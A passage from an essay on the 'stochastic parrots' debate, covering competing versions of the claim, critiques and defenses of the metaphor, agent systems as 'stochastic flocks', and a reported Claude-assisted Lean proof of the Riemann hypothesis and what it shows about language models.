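The verdict on the Markovian version is right in substance but overlooks a sense in which GPT-3 is a Markov chain. The next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state, so GPT-3 qualifies if the state is everything in its window of 2,048 tokens. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are around 10^9,600 possible states, so no training set could supply counts for more than a tiny fraction of them. The mistake is to claim that the model works from a table of such counts.

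A commenter on the post doubts that the 2021 paper made this claim, since Bender and colleagues describe the "big steps" from simple word-counting models to transformers. According to the commenter, they made the weaker claim that a model with only pretraining predicts how likely a token is from its context. The commenter thinks this is correct but no longer applies to models with further training. Still, the word "haphazardly" in the paper's famous sentence suggests something cruder, so the post's reading has some basis.

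The same commenter notices that the list leaves out grounding, the connection between words and things that the catapult and bear examples were about. This omission is serious because the 2021 paper based its claim about meaning on that argument. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges poses a dilemma for anyone who still relies on it. If "language model" means a system trained only to predict strings, as in the paper, the argument no longer covers the leading systems. If it means today's chatbots, they have also learned from images, from running code and from programs that check proofs, and Bender and Koller accepted that unit tests gave a learner "partial grounding". A defender would probably need a new argument about what such training fails to teach.

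The seven versions help explain why the dispute continues. People who agree that chatbots are "stochastic parrots" may disagree about what would change their minds, and someone who loses the argument over one version can switch to defending another without noticing.

### Keeping the metaphor, and dropping it

*In defense of stochastic parrots*, an essay from February 2026, keeps the phrase as a plain description. It calls chatbots stochastic because a program draws each token at random from a distribution, much as a poker hand is random but has known odds, and parrots because no conscious creature produces the words. The essay accepts that chatbots are useful to millions of people, but treats this as the problem. It argues that students find them useful because they remove the effort through which students learn.

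That makes the metaphor compatible with Piper's evidence, but the essay's account of the technology is shaky. It describes a model as consulting a "statistical word ledger", but a network's weights are nothing like a ledger of words. Randomness isn't essential either, since a program can always take the most probable token without changing the model. The essay also asserts that no objective measure can judge all of a deployed model's output. That is fair for poems, but a program can check whether code passes its tests.

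Two of the 2021 paper's authors, Bender and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the essay. They disliked being called AI skeptics and disputed its original statement that they had meant the phrase to be derogatory. The essay's author withdrew "derogatory" and kept "skeptic".

Eryk Salvaggio has defended the 2021 paper but moved away from the parrot metaphor when writing about agents, which are systems that use language models to carry out multi-step tasks. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio discusses a diagram from an Anthropic employee in which several copies of Claude regulate one another, and proposes calling such systems "stochastic flocks". Salvaggio changed the term partly because audiences often stop listening when they hear "stochastic parrots", and partly because Mitchell had published an essay denying that AI is a stochastic parrot. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic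 Parrots*, Mitchell still applies the phrase to language models but not to the larger AI systems built around them.

Bender replied that the hostility to the metaphor is "not unrelated to misogyny", and asked Salvaggio to consider the privilege of being able to walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny. Misogyny may well explain some of the anger, but it doesn't affect whether the metaphor describes agents accurately.

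A technical argument supports treating agents separately. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that the models are, mechanically, next-token predictors. In an agent, though, some tokens are commands to other programs, and the results return to the model as new text. GeneGPT, a system that lets a language model query genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Most of that difference comes from what the model can look up, so we can infer little about how well the whole system works from how the model was pretrained.

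Salvaggio mainly argues that serious criticism of AI never depended on the systems being useless. An agent that works can still spread faulty software and make it unclear who is responsible. Gyges similarly argues that a government can only use language models for surveillance if they work, so insisting that they don't work makes such surveillance harder to oppose.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

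On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies tight limits on how irregularly the primes are spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced the news under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

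This is better evidence than a fluent essay because the checkers don't interpret anything charitably. Bender argued in a March 2025 debate that a chatbot makes sense only because we make sense of what it writes (described in Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, 2025). That could explain why the castaway in the octopus story liked "Cool idea, great job!", but not why Lean accepts a proof, since Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

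Luck doesn't explain the result either. If each of 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, only about one attempt in 24 million would be free of errors. A model can run the checker and fix what fails, so it doesn't have to get everything right the first time. But it still has to find steps that lead to the conclusion, and there was no published proof to copy.

Whether Claude "only recombined text" depends on what counts as recombining. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. In that sense, every proof, including those people write, recombines familiar symbols. But if the claim is that a model joins passages it has seen according to how often they go together, Claude's proof is very strong evidence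 against it.

Claude's share of the credit is a separate matter. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Alpöge may have supplied ideas that Claude would not have found, but he can hardly have written 17 million lines of Lean code himself. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

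The proof is much weaker evidence about communicative intent. Under Hilbert's definition, a sequence of statements is a proof whether or not anyone meant something by it, so the same lines would be valid even if a random number generator had produced them. Lean checks form, which Bender and Koller never denied a machine could master.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have traditionally contained ideas that one mathematician can grasp and pass on to another. Alpöge released no paper explaining the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said it would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and the real length was about 60,000. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had predicted in his 2025 debate with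 Bender that people would not accept AI breakthroughs in mathematics until they fully understood them. People accepted this proof as correct within a day, though Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which may take years.

Aaronson meant his title ironically, but many people on social media scolded him for insulting the models. The words alone don't settle what he meant, so readers have to infer his communicative intent to understand the title, though they don't have to do so to check the proof.

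If Claude tailored an explanation of the proof to a particular reader's knowledge, that would be more relevant evidence, because it would require some model of that reader. People would still disagree about what it showed. Piantadosi and Hill count internal states that cause a model's output as one kind of intent. Someone who thinks intent requires being accountable for what one says would want to know who takes responsibility if the explanation is wrong.
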